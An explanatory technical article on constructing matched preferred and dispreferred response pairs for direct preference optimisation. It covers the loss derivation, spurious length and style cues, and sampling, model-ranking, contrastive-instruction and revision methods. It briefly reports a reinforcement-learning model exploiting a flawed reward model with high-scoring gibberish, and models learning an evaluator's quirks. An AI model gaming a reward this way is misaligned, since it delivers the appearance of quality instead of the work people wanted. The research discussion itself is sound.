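# Generating matched preferred and dispreferred responses for preference optimisation

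## What does a model learn from a preferred and a dispreferred response?

Preference optimisation is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It starts with a model that can already continue text and usually follow instructions. Developers train this model on comparisons, each containing a prompt, two responses, and a label that marks one response as better. A person or another language model supplies the label. The better response is called the preferred response ("chosen" or "winning" in many papers), and the other is the dispreferred response ("rejected" or "losing").

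Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used method for training on preference pairs. It makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the dispreferred one. The label applies to the whole response, but two responses to the same prompt usually differ in many ways. A model can learn any of these differences, including ones in length or tone that nobody meant to teach. To avoid this, developers can build matched pairs, in which the two responses differ in the intended respect and as little as possible otherwise.

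### From a comparison to a loss

The starting point is a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

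where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters.

Earlier practice used this formula to fit a reward model, a separate network that scores responses, and then ran reinforcement learning against those scores. The reinforcement learning had two aims in tension: high reward, and a small distance from the reference model, a frozen copy of the target model (the model in training) as it stood at the start. A constant $\beta$ sets the price of distance. This trade-off has an exact solution. The best model $\pi^*$ takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales:

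$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, so it is very expensive to estimate. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, got round it by solving the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ term is the same for both and drops out of the difference. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can compute, and the separate reward model becomes unnecessary. The loss for one pair is

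$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\,\big[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. The target model, with parameters $\theta$, produces $y$ in answer to $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. The reference model, which is the target model at the start of training, does so with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is the natural logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so it is positive if the response has become more likely and negative if it has become less likely. The lead of the preferred response is $m$. Training lowers the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over all pairs.

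*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct discusses a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and at one point miscounts those three as two. Simplified, the preferred response is "Three are in Paris" and the dispreferred response is "Two are in Paris". Before training, the target and reference models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Suppose that after some steps the log-ratios are +0.5 and −0.3, so the right answer is about 1.65 times as likely as at the start and the wrong one about 0.74 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the lead is $0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.08$, and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.08)$, about 0.654.

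Log-ratios of −0.2 and −1.0 would give the same loss of 0.654, because they are also 0.8 apart. The loss depends only on this gap, so the preferred response can become less likely even as the gap grows, which is called likelihood displacement. *GAW-PO* (2026) notes that this can happen particularly when the two responses differ in only a few tokens.

The gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, combines a term that would raise the log-probability of the preferred response with one that would lower that of the dispreferred response, both multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. The two terms act on the same parameters and can interfere, so both log-probabilities may rise or both may fall while the gap between them widens. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start and 0.48 in the Paris example. It rises towards 1 for a pair that the model ranks in the wrong order and falls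 towards 0 once the preferred response has a large lead. With $\beta = 0.1$ it falls slowly, reaching 0.1 only when the preferred response's log-ratio is about 22 higher than the other's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

### The same loss, token by token

Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the prompt and on all the tokens before it. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the lead is also

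$$m = \beta\left[\sum_{t} a_t^w - \sum_{t} a_t^l\right], \qquad a_t = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and the superscripts $w$ and $l$ mark the preferred and the dispreferred response. The same $\beta$ multiplies every token, whether it is the number that makes the answer right or a comma. As Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, point out, equal coefficients do not mean equal gradients, because a token's effect on the parameters depends on its context.

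If we lengthen the example to "Of the five restaurants, three are in Paris" and "Of the five restaurants, two are in Paris", the two responses have the same tokens up to the comma, and each of those tokens has the same text before it. Each $a_t$ in this opening therefore has the same value in both responses, and the subtraction cancels it. The gradients cancel too, as Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in a token-level derivation in *TAB-PO*. The cancellation is exact for any parameter values because no token's probability depends on later text. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) uses the same fact to save computation by processing the prompt, which both sequences share, only once. The loss therefore doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of a shared opening, though that probability may still drift because the model uses the same parameters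 for every token.

After the first difference, matching words no longer cancel because the text before them differs. "Paris" follows "three are in" in one response and "two are in" in the other, so it has two separate conditional probabilities, and training can change one without changing the other.

How much of the gradient remains after the subtraction has to be measured. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 small, a very old model even then, on pairs such as "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the same sentence with "negative". The gradients of the two contrasting words pointed in partly opposite directions. The gradients of the identical words were much more alike, and some were almost parallel. Nearly parallel gradients of similar size mostly cancel, so each identical word should leave only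 a small remainder, but these remainders can add up over the many words of a long ending.

The sum also doesn't show which words account for a change. The +0.5 on "Three are in Paris" could be +0.56 on "Three" and −0.02 on each of the other three words, or +0.05 on "Three" and +0.15 on each of the others. The loss is 0.654 in both cases, although only in the first case has the model learned much about the count.

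Still, a model trained on whole responses can sometimes identify the specific words that make a response worse. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B, another small and now dated model, on summaries of Reddit posts. They then introduced two errors into a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. When they computed $\beta a_t$ for each token, the wrong tokens stood out and the values of the rest hardly changed. They inspected this example by eye and call for larger studies.

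The other pairs plausibly explain the success. A word like "are" appears about equally often in preferred and dispreferred responses, so its contributions tend to average out over the data, whereas errors appear mostly in dispreferred ones. Results from Saini and colleagues fit this explanation. In HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, 69 token types made up 55.1% of all response tokens. When they cut responses down to their frequent tokens alone and scored the fragments with a frozen reward model, its rankings agreed with the human labels 51.7% of the time, about chance, compared with 67.8% for the complete responses. The comparison is rough, because cutting up a response damages it in other ways too.

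Averaging removes only what falls on both sides equally often.

### When the better answer is also longer and more formal

In another version of the restaurant example, the preferred response is "Having reviewed the table, I can confirm that three of the five establishments are situated in Paris." The dispreferred response is "Two are in Paris." A labeller chose the first because its count is right, but it is also more formal and longer, with seventeen words against four.

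The loss depends on this pair only through the two total log-ratios. The lead grows if the target model shifts probability towards correct counts, but it also grows if the model shifts probability towards long or formal answers. The formula has no term for the labeller's reason, so the same lead lowers the loss by the same amount in each case.

*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) makes this precise with a simplified model, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $e^{\theta^\top \phi(x,y)}$. The vector $\phi$ lists features of the response and $\theta$ holds one weight per feature. Some features are core, meaning that the preference really depends on them, and others are spurious, meaning that they merely go along with it in the training data. For such a model a DPO step on one pair changes the weights by a multiple of

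$$\Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l),$$

the plain difference between the two feature lists. Score correctness as 1 or 0 and formality as 1 or 0. The restaurant pair then has $\Delta\phi = (1, 1)$, and the step raises both weights equally. Add a second pair, in which the right answer is casual and the wrong one formal, and its difference is $(1, -1)$. The average is now $(1, 0)$: the first step teaches correctness and leaves formality alone. A real network has no fixed list of features, and it may pick up one difference much sooner than another. The calculation shows what the loss permits, and it permits formality as readily as arithmetic.

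At the start of training, every pair has the same weighting factor of 0.5, so the first step follows the mean of $\Delta\phi$ over the whole dataset. If preferred responses are more formal on average, the model becomes more formal at once. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports this result from an analysis by Moya and colleagues, which also found that style can gain weight even when the mean difference in style is zero, if style is correlated with content across the pairs.

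In real data the mean is often far from zero. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that in 58.7% of the judgements in MultiPref, a preference corpus, one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, and the longer one won about 2.7 times as often as it lost. In 26.4% of the judgements, only one response contained markdown. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred responses in comparisons of clinical answers were also longer, but not correspondingly better in the qualities that affect safety.

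Some of those labellers may have wanted length. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset in which annotators wrote down their reasons, 49.4% of the justifications contain words related to correctness and 31.2% contain words related to verbosity. Keyword counts are crude, and a mention of verbosity can be praise or complaint. But they do show that the text alone doesn't determine whether a difference is accidental. The same extra sentence can be what the model is meant to learn in one pair and noise in another, depending on what the person who built the pair intended, and a label alone doesn't record that intention.

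The problem is worse when the two responses are written separately. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the differences between such responses are often superficial, so DPO may fit the style instead of the substance. How much trained models do this has to be measured, but *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports signs of it in data from a single pair of generator models.

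### What "matched" has to mean

Word overlap is only a stand-in for whether a pair is matched. The responses in the Paris example share most of their words, but so do "Three are in Paris" and "Three are in Paris, obviously", which differ only in tone. An extra difference in wording can also be harmless. If the wrong count had been one, the dispreferred response would have needed "One is in Paris", where the verb changes only because the number does.

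The two responses should match in every respect that the pair is not meant to teach. In the notation above, the spurious part of $\Delta\phi$ should be zero and the core part should be nonzero. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue on practical grounds that responses with fewer differences leave fewer possible explanations for the label. Their own example shows how hard this is to achieve. The stronger model that corrected the Paris count also added a percentage and a remark about the city's status as a culinary capital, and the preferred response included all of these changes.

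Some unintended difference between the paired responses is nearly unavoidable, so the whole dataset needs checking as well as each pair. A correction that adds ten words does little harm if other corrections remove ten. But if every correction adds ten words, the model will learn to prefer longer responses, even though each pair may look closely matched to a reader.

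## How are pairs made from two separate responses?

Developers usually make preference pairs from two complete responses to the same prompt, without editing either one, and then decide which response training should favour. They can have a labeller, either a person or a model, score the responses. They can also set a rule in advance, such as always preferring the response from the stronger of two models, or the one that a single model wrote under the better of two instructions. Each of these methods makes some accidental differences between preferred and dispreferred responses consistent across pairs, so those differences don't average out over the dataset.

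### Sampling several responses and scoring them

A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different responses. A developer samples several responses from one model and has a labeller score them. The developer then keeps the highest-scoring response as the preferred one and the lowest-scoring as the dispreferred one.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, used this recipe to train models that reframe bad events. Given a statement like "This failure proves I'm worthless", the model should attribute the failure to causes that are temporary, specific and outside the person. The researchers sampled candidate rewrites at a temperature of 0.9, which makes token choice slightly less random than sampling from the model's own probabilities. An evaluator model rated each candidate from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including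 coherence and constructive coping. The researchers then paired the candidates with the highest and lowest average ratings, breaking ties at random.

A filter then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.5. With four whole-number ratings, that means two rating points in total, for example one point on each of two qualities. This removes pairs whose label a small scoring error could flip. A second filter removed near-duplicates, meaning pairs with a ROUGE-L above 0.95. ROUGE-L measures the overlap of two texts by the length of the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed.

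The near-duplicate filter makes sense for sampled text, because a large score gap between two almost identical responses is more likely to be a scoring error than a real difference. But it would also remove an ideal matched pair. If two 40-word responses differ only in that one has "three" where the other has "two", 39 words match and ROUGE-L is 0.975. Pairs that differ by one word pass the filter only if the responses are 20 words or shorter, so anyone who makes pairs by substitution has to drop or change the filter.

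Both responses come from the same model and the same prompt, so any fixed difference in style between the preferred and dispreferred responses comes from the scoring. Suppose that longer responses tend to score higher, with a correlation of 0.3 between length and score, and that both roughly follow a normal distribution. If the labeller chooses between two samples, the preferred response will be longer by 0.34 standard deviations on average. With the best and worst of five samples, the average difference is 0.70. The gap in every other feature that correlates with the score grows by the same factor, including the quality that the developer wants to teach. More samples therefore widen the gap in quality without making the pair better matched, and a minimum score gap has much the same effect.

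Zhou and colleagues worried that their models might learn the evaluator's preferences instead of learning to reframe better, so they ran three checks that did not use the rating scheme. The density of absolutist words fell by about half after training, a separate emotion classifier detected less fear in the text, and a domain expert who did not see the ratings preferred the trained model's output in 84 of 100 comparisons. The evaluator's preferences are unlikely to explain all of these results, but none of the checks controls for length.

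Fewer than half of the differences between two sampled responses may be ones that the model should learn from the pair. In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B-Chat and paired the best with the worst according to a reward model. They then had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences in each of 200 pairs. About 64% of these differences concerned relevant qualities such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and only 42% both concerned such qualities and favoured the preferred response.

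A developer can also look for closer pairs among existing samples. Huang and Goyal tried this by choosing the two responses with the largest reward margin relative to their distance, instead of the largest margin overall. The average edit distance, which is the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, fell from 427 to 370, still far more than a one-word correction. The reward margin also fell, from 0.0282 to 0.0252.

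### Preferring a stronger model to a weaker one

Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, estimated that using GPT-4 to label pairs for a dataset of five million examples would cost $150,000. They avoided this cost by ranking models instead of individual responses. They added responses from ChatGPT and GPT-4 to the Alpaca dataset, which already had InstructGPT responses to its 52,000 instructions, and in every pair preferred the response from the higher-ranked model.

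The ranking came from AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares responses. GPT-4 beat InstructGPT in 95.3% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 83.5%, and ChatGPT beat InstructGPT in 89.4%. If these rates held for the Alpaca instructions, about one label in 21 would be wrong for GPT-4 against InstructGPT and one in six for GPT-4 against ChatGPT. The true error rates may be higher, since GPT-4 was judging its own text.

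A fixed label is wrong more often when the two models are closer in strength. Huang and Goyal generated one response per prompt with Gemma-2-9B-IT and one with the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their reward model scored Gemma's response higher in only about 70% of pairs, so always labelling Gemma's response as preferred contradicts the scores in the other 30%. The average reward margin is 0.0203 when the labels follow the scores and 0.0102 when Gemma's response is always preferred. These figures imply an average margin of about 0.017 in the contradicted pairs and 0.022 in the rest, so the contradictions were not just near-ties, although the reward model can also be wrong.

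A bigger problem remains even if every label is right. One model now writes every preferred response and the other writes every dispreferred one, so the target model can lower the loss on every pair by writing more like the first and less like the second in vocabulary, layout, length or any other habit in which they differ. In Huang and Goyal's data, the preferred responses contained more emojis, and this difference also appeared in the trained model's output.

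Labelling each pair separately weakens this effect. If Gemma's response is preferred in 70% of pairs and dispreferred in 30%, and emojis don't influence the labeller, the average difference in emojis shrinks to 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of what the fixed rule gives. The stronger model's habits are still more common in preferred responses than in dispreferred ones.

Xu and colleagues may have seen an extreme case when they trained a reward model on their pairs and then ran reinforcement learning against it. When asked for a vegan version of a fried rice recipe, the resulting model produced gibberish that received a reward of 34.6, while a coherent answer received 22.2. They suspect that the reward model had learned to rely on accidental differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT, but they didn't test this directly. DPO on the same pairs caused no such collapse.

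Xu and colleagues also compared combinations of models by training LLaMA-7B with DPO on pairs from each. GPT-4 judged the results against a LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses. Training on pairs that preferred GPT-4's responses over InstructGPT's won 59.6% of comparisons, GPT-4 over ChatGPT won 56.0%, and ChatGPT over InstructGPT won 48.6%. The researchers suggest that the widest gap between models worked best because it produced the fewest wrong labels. The quality of the preferred responses probably mattered too, since plain fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses alone won 61.2%. DPO was more useful as a second stage. When training started from the model fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses, one pass of DPO gave a win rate of 70.4%, compared with 65.1% for one pass of further fine-tuning on GPT-4's responses.

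They also ordered the pairs from easy to hard. Pairs that preferred a GPT-4 response to an InstructGPT one counted as easy, because the gap in quality is wide, and pairs that preferred a ChatGPT response to an InstructGPT one counted as hard. Training started with only easy pairs, and the probability of drawing a hard pair rose linearly to 1 by the end of one pass through the data. This schedule gave a win rate of 72.5%, compared with 70.4% for easy pairs alone and 68.8% for the reverse order.

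These differences are weak evidence for the ordering. With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 70% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a gain of 2.1 points could be chance. On a second benchmark of 218 prompts, the reverse order did better against the same opponent (74.1% vs. 71.3%) and worse against a model fine-tuned on GPT-4's responses (47.4% vs. 57.4%). *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to individual pairs, sorting them from largest contrast to smallest, which would put closely matched pairs last.

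### Giving one model two opposite instructions

Using the same model to write both responses removes differences that come from the habits of two different authors. In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) made pairs this way with the base models LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B. They made two copies of a dialogue that ended where the assistant should reply. Just before the reply, they inserted a short description such as "(harmless response)" in one copy and "(harmful response)" in the other. The model completed both copies, and the completion of the harmless copy became the preferred response. They used the pairs to train a preference model for reinforcement learning. To use the pairs for DPO, a developer would attach both responses to the original dialogue, because the DPO loss compares two responses to the same prompt.

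One of their dialogues is about ruining someone's reputation. When LLaMA-7B answered the plain prompt twice, both replies helped with the smear, and the same model, acting as labeller, gave one of them a 58% chance of being better. When given opposite instructions, the model began one reply with "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons" and the other with "By all means, please do", so that pair doesn't need to be scored.

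The instruction can supply the label because it shifts the odds. In a simplified model from Yang and colleagues, the harmlessness of a response follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is $\mu_+$ under the good instruction and $\mu_-$ under the bad one. The label is right whenever the first response really is more harmless, which happens with probability

$$P(\text{label right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

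where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the instructions make no difference, the label is a coin toss. A separation of 1 makes it right 76% of the time, and a separation of 3 about 98%. For comparison, a labeller whose errors vary as much as the responses themselves is right 75% of the time on two ordinary samples. The instructions therefore have to move the means apart by about 0.95 before they beat that labeller.

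In practice the separation was smaller. Yang and colleagues checked the labels with a reward model trained on human preferences. The instruction's label agreed with it as follows, next to the labels that LLaMA gave to ordinary samples:

| Model that wrote the pairs | Quality | Label from the instruction | Label from scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | harmlessness | 54% | 44% |
| LLaMA-7B | helpfulness | 68% | 56% |
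| LLaMA-30B | harmlessness | 60% | 46% |
| LLaMA-30B | helpfulness | 74% | 66% |

By this measure, between a quarter and nearly half of the instruction's labels were wrong. In the simplified model, 54% corresponds to a separation of only 0.14 and 74% to 0.91. The reward model also makes mistakes, which would pull the percentages towards 50%, so the real separation may have been larger.

Labels can be wrong when the model misunderstands the instruction, or when it happens to produce a poor response to the instruction meant to elicit a good one. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) gives both as reasons not to trust the instruction alone, and has the model score the two responses using another pair of contrasting prompts. Labels are also arbitrary when the instruction makes little difference to the response. For example, a question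 about pizza dough may get an equally harmless answer under either instruction.

Yang and colleagues worded the two instructions as similarly as possible to limit accidental differences, but an instruction can still change more than intended. When their descriptions mentioned politeness, the trained model soon began opening most responses with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of those mentions. When the descriptions covered only harmlessness, the trained model often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, since such replies are rarely harmful.

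The change in length is harder to interpret. The model averaged 118 tokens per response after training for helpfulness on the LLaMA-7B pairs, compared with 35 after training on scored samples and 79 before training. Yang and colleagues point out that longer answers may be more helpful. But a model told to be unhelpful may also write less, and the label doesn't show which explanation is correct.

### Cost, label noise and distance

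| | Scored samples | Stronger over weaker model | Opposite instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work per pair | several responses, all scored | two responses, often already available | two responses |
| The label is wrong when | the labeller misjudges | the weaker model answers better | the instruction fails to have its effect |
| Likely accidental differences | anything that raises the score | the habits of the two models | side effects of the instructions |
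| Text from the target model | both responses, if it writes the samples | one response at most | both, but under altered prompts |

Pairs from other models also cost less, because developers can reuse them for any target model instead of generating and scoring new on-policy samples for each one.

Whether the instruction or a scoring model gives less noisy labels depends on how good the scoring model is. Yang and colleagues tested this by keeping the pairs generated from opposite instructions and relabelling them with LLaMA's own scores. With LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the instruction's labels in 86% of comparisons on harmlessness. With LLaMA-30B, it preferred that model in 55% of comparisons on harmlessness, but on story outlines it preferred the model trained on scored labels in 64%. Both LLaMA models are very weak by the standards of 2026. Current models judge responses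 much better, which favours scoring, but they also follow instructions better, so these results don't settle which labels are less noisy with current models.

None of the methods produces close pairs. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured vocabulary overlap, the tokens that occur in both responses as a share of those that occur in either. It was 39% for two samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote the preferred response and Llama the dispreferred one, and 18% for scored responses from a mix of other models. Huang and Goyal's edit distances show a similar pattern, with 427 tokens between Llama-2's own samples and 542 between Gemma's and Mistral's responses. Opposite instructions keep the author constant but make the content diverge, and the two replies about the smear share hardly any words.

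Two responses sampled from the target model can be further apart by some measures than two from another model. Huang and Goyal also measured the gap between the target model's log-probabilities for the two responses. For Llama-2, the average gap was 32 between its own samples and 226 between Gemma's and Mistral's responses. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, however, it was 120 between its own samples and only 85 between two samples from Gemma.

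The quality of the responses relative to the target model's own also matters. According to D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, about 80% of the preferred responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, come from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They give the example of a preferred response that scores 8 out of 10, a dispreferred one that scores 6, and a target model whose responses usually score 9. The label is correct, but the target model may get worse if training makes the preferred response more likely.

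## How is one response revised into a better or worse version?

A developer can also have a reviser edit a single response, then pair the original with the edited copy. The copy is the preferred response if the reviser was told to improve the original, and the dispreferred one if the reviser was told to make it worse. Because the instruction supplies the label, nobody has to score the two responses. Any text the reviser leaves alone appears in both.

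### Correcting the target model's own answer

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues call their version CLAIR, short for Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions. The target model $M$ answers a prompt $x$, and this answer becomes the dispreferred response. A stronger model then edits it into the preferred response:

$$y_l = M(x), \qquad y_w = \text{Reviser}(x, y_l).$$

The target model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reviser was GPT-4-turbo, both now old models. The prompt tells the reviser to act as a teacher and "minimally improve" a student's answer, making it clearer, more correct and more engaging. The reviser is also told to copy every part that needs no correction and not to hint that the result is a correction. Without this last rule, a phrase like "here is the corrected answer" could appear only in preferred responses, and the target model could learn to write it. The reviser first reasons about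 what to improve, but this reasoning is not included in the pair.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues discarded revisions that broke the required format or changed the length too much. Excessive length changes mostly happened when the reviser had misunderstood the prompt. About 29,000 pairs remained from 32,000 prompts.

The corrected answer about the Paris restaurants is one of these revisions. GPT-4-turbo kept the outline of Llama's answer but added the percentage and the culinary remark, because the prompt asks for a more engaging answer as well as a more correct one. A developer who wants the pairs to teach only accuracy should leave engagement out of the prompt.

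Argilla's *CLAIR*, a documentation page for a software library that implements the method, contains a complete revision by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The question is how many gaps there are between the Earth and the Moon, and the original answer explains in about 150 words that there are none. In its reasoning, the reviser calls this answer "clear and concise" and points out no factual mistake, but suggests three improvements in wording. The revision changes "no gaps" to "no physical gaps or empty spaces", adds a sentence explaining why the distance varies, and shortens the summary. It is 12 words longer than the original.

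One of the edits makes the answer worse. The revised text denies any "significant separation" between the Moon and the Earth, one paragraph after giving the distance as 384,400 kilometres. CLAIR would still label this version as preferred, because it never checks whether a revision is an improvement. A single example can't show how often this happens, but the prompt gives the reviser no way to leave a good answer alone, so some pairs will probably contain unnecessary changes.

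### How small is a minimal revision?

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured closeness in four datasets built from the same prompts. The edit distance here counts characters instead of tokens.

| Preferred and dispreferred response | Vocabulary overlap | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision and Llama's original | 43.11% | 1,108 |
| Two samples from Llama | 39.06% | 1,258 |
| A fresh answer from GPT-4-turbo and Llama's answer | 24.35% | 1,607 |
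| Scored responses from a mix of other models | 18.05% | 1,203 |

The mix of other models has a fairly low edit distance only because its answers are shorter.

When GPT-4-turbo revises Llama's response instead of writing a fresh answer, the edit distance between the preferred and dispreferred responses is 31% lower. Llama wrote the dispreferred response in both cases, so this is a clear effect of editing. Compared with two samples from Llama, the revised pair's edit distance is only 12% lower, and its token overlap is four percentage points higher, at 43%. If both responses have the same number of distinct tokens, this overlap means that about 60% of the distinct tokens in one also occur in the other, compared with 56% for two Llama samples.

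A revision described as "minimal" can still be large. An edit distance of 1,108 characters corresponds to roughly 180 words of English, far more than it takes to correct a number. Vocabulary overlap misses some changes entirely, such as reordered words or a "not" added to a response that already contains one.

A very small revision may not be the best one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between how much a revision changes and how much it improves the response, and they don't know which balance is best for training. They suggest testing this by building versions of the dataset with increasingly heavy revisions.

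CLAIR also keeps part of the problem with having a stronger model write all the preferred responses. Llama wrote every dispreferred response and GPT-4-turbo made every revision, so patterns typical of GPT-4-turbo still appear only in the preferred responses, though in less of the text. In the training experiment, CLAIR pairs produced the largest gain on the main benchmark, but only with a loss function other than DPO.

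### Editing with the better response as a guide

In BMC ("bridging and modeling correlations"), Jiang and colleagues start from an existing pair and show the reviser both responses. Bridging is the revision itself, and modelling changes the DPO loss to give edited tokens more weight.

The reviser edits the dispreferred response $y_l$ and uses the preferred response $y_w$ as a guide to what needs fixing. The result, $\tilde{y}_w$, takes the place of $y_w$ in the training data:

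$$\tilde{y}_w = \text{Reviser}(x, y_w, y_l), \qquad (y_w, y_l) \longrightarrow (\tilde{y}_w, y_l).$$

In one example, a multiple-choice question asks about a man who felt pride at his new mile time. The correct answer is C, "improve yourself". The dispreferred response says that he was proud of "passing a mile race" and that he "passed a class", and chooses D. The preferred response chooses C but uses entirely different sentences. The reviser replaced "passing a mile race" with "his new mile time", "passed a class" with "improved himself", and D with C. It kept everything else, including the clumsy sentence structure, so the revised response follows the preferred response's reasoning while keeping most of the dispreferred response's wording.

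For question answering and mathematics, the original preferred responses were the reference solutions in the datasets, and the dispreferred ones came from the target model, a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B. For these tasks, the reviser is prompted to change the fewest words that will correct the mistakes, or to output "None" if the response is already good enough. Jiang and colleagues removed the pairs marked "None", which were 31% of those for question answering and 43% of those for mathematics. They removed the same pairs from the data for the methods they compared with BMC, so the filter didn't give BMC an advantage.

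For general instructions, both responses came from UltraFeedback rather than from the target models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4 did the revising for all tasks. Revising the 61,135 general pairs cost an estimated $876, or about 1.4 cents each. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct did the revising instead, the trained models scored almost as well on the benchmark for general instructions (21.8% vs. 22.4% with GPT-4).

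Jiang and colleagues also sorted about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs into six equal groups by normalised edit distance, where 0 means identical texts. Revision reduced the distance in every group, from 0.57 to 0.45 in the closest and from 0.95 to 0.84 in the most distant. The distances after revision were still large, as with CLAIR.

They then trained Llama-3-8B with ordinary DPO on each group separately. Revised pairs gave a higher win rate than the originals in all six groups, by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points. Among the revised groups, the win rate rose from 10.8% at a distance of 0.45 to 14.3% at 0.61, then fell to 10.6% at 0.84. The groups contain different prompts, so distance may not be the cause, but the result does not support the idea that closer pairs are always better.

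Shared text isn't enough by itself, either. In another comparison, a model created the dispreferred response by keeping the beginning of the preferred one and writing a new ending. DPO on these pairs did slightly worse than DPO on the original pairs in every group of tasks. This is plausible because the identical opening cancels in the loss, leaving only the two unmatched endings.

### Extra weight for the words that changed

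Jiang and colleagues thought DPO's equal coefficients were too coarse for revised pairs, which differ in only a few edited tokens. They inspected one pair after DPO training and found nearly uniform values across its tokens, although a few wrong tokens stood out. The wrong tokens stood out much more clearly in the altered Reddit summary, but each observation comes from a single example.

BMC aligns the two responses, marks the tokens that differ, and multiplies each token's log-ratio $a_t$ by a weight $\lambda_t$:

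$$m = \beta\left[\sum_t \lambda_t^w a_t^w - \sum_t \lambda_t^l a_t^l\right], \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases} 1 + \min\!\left(\dfrac{1}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},\, \delta\right) & \text{if } y_t \text{ differs,} \\[2ex] 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The less probable an edited token is under the current target model, the larger its weight, up to a limit set by $\delta$. Training treats this weight as a constant when it computes the gradient, so the model isn't trained to lower the loss by changing the token weights.

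A probability is at most 1, so its inverse is at least 1 and every edited token has a weight of at least 2. With $\delta = 3$, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 2.1, one with probability 0.5 gets 3, and one with probability one third or lower gets the maximum of 4. For general instructions, Jiang and colleagues set $\delta = 2$, which limited the weights of edited tokens to between 2 and 3. In that setting, most of the effect must come from the extra weight that all edited tokens receive, with a smaller adjustment for the model's confidence.

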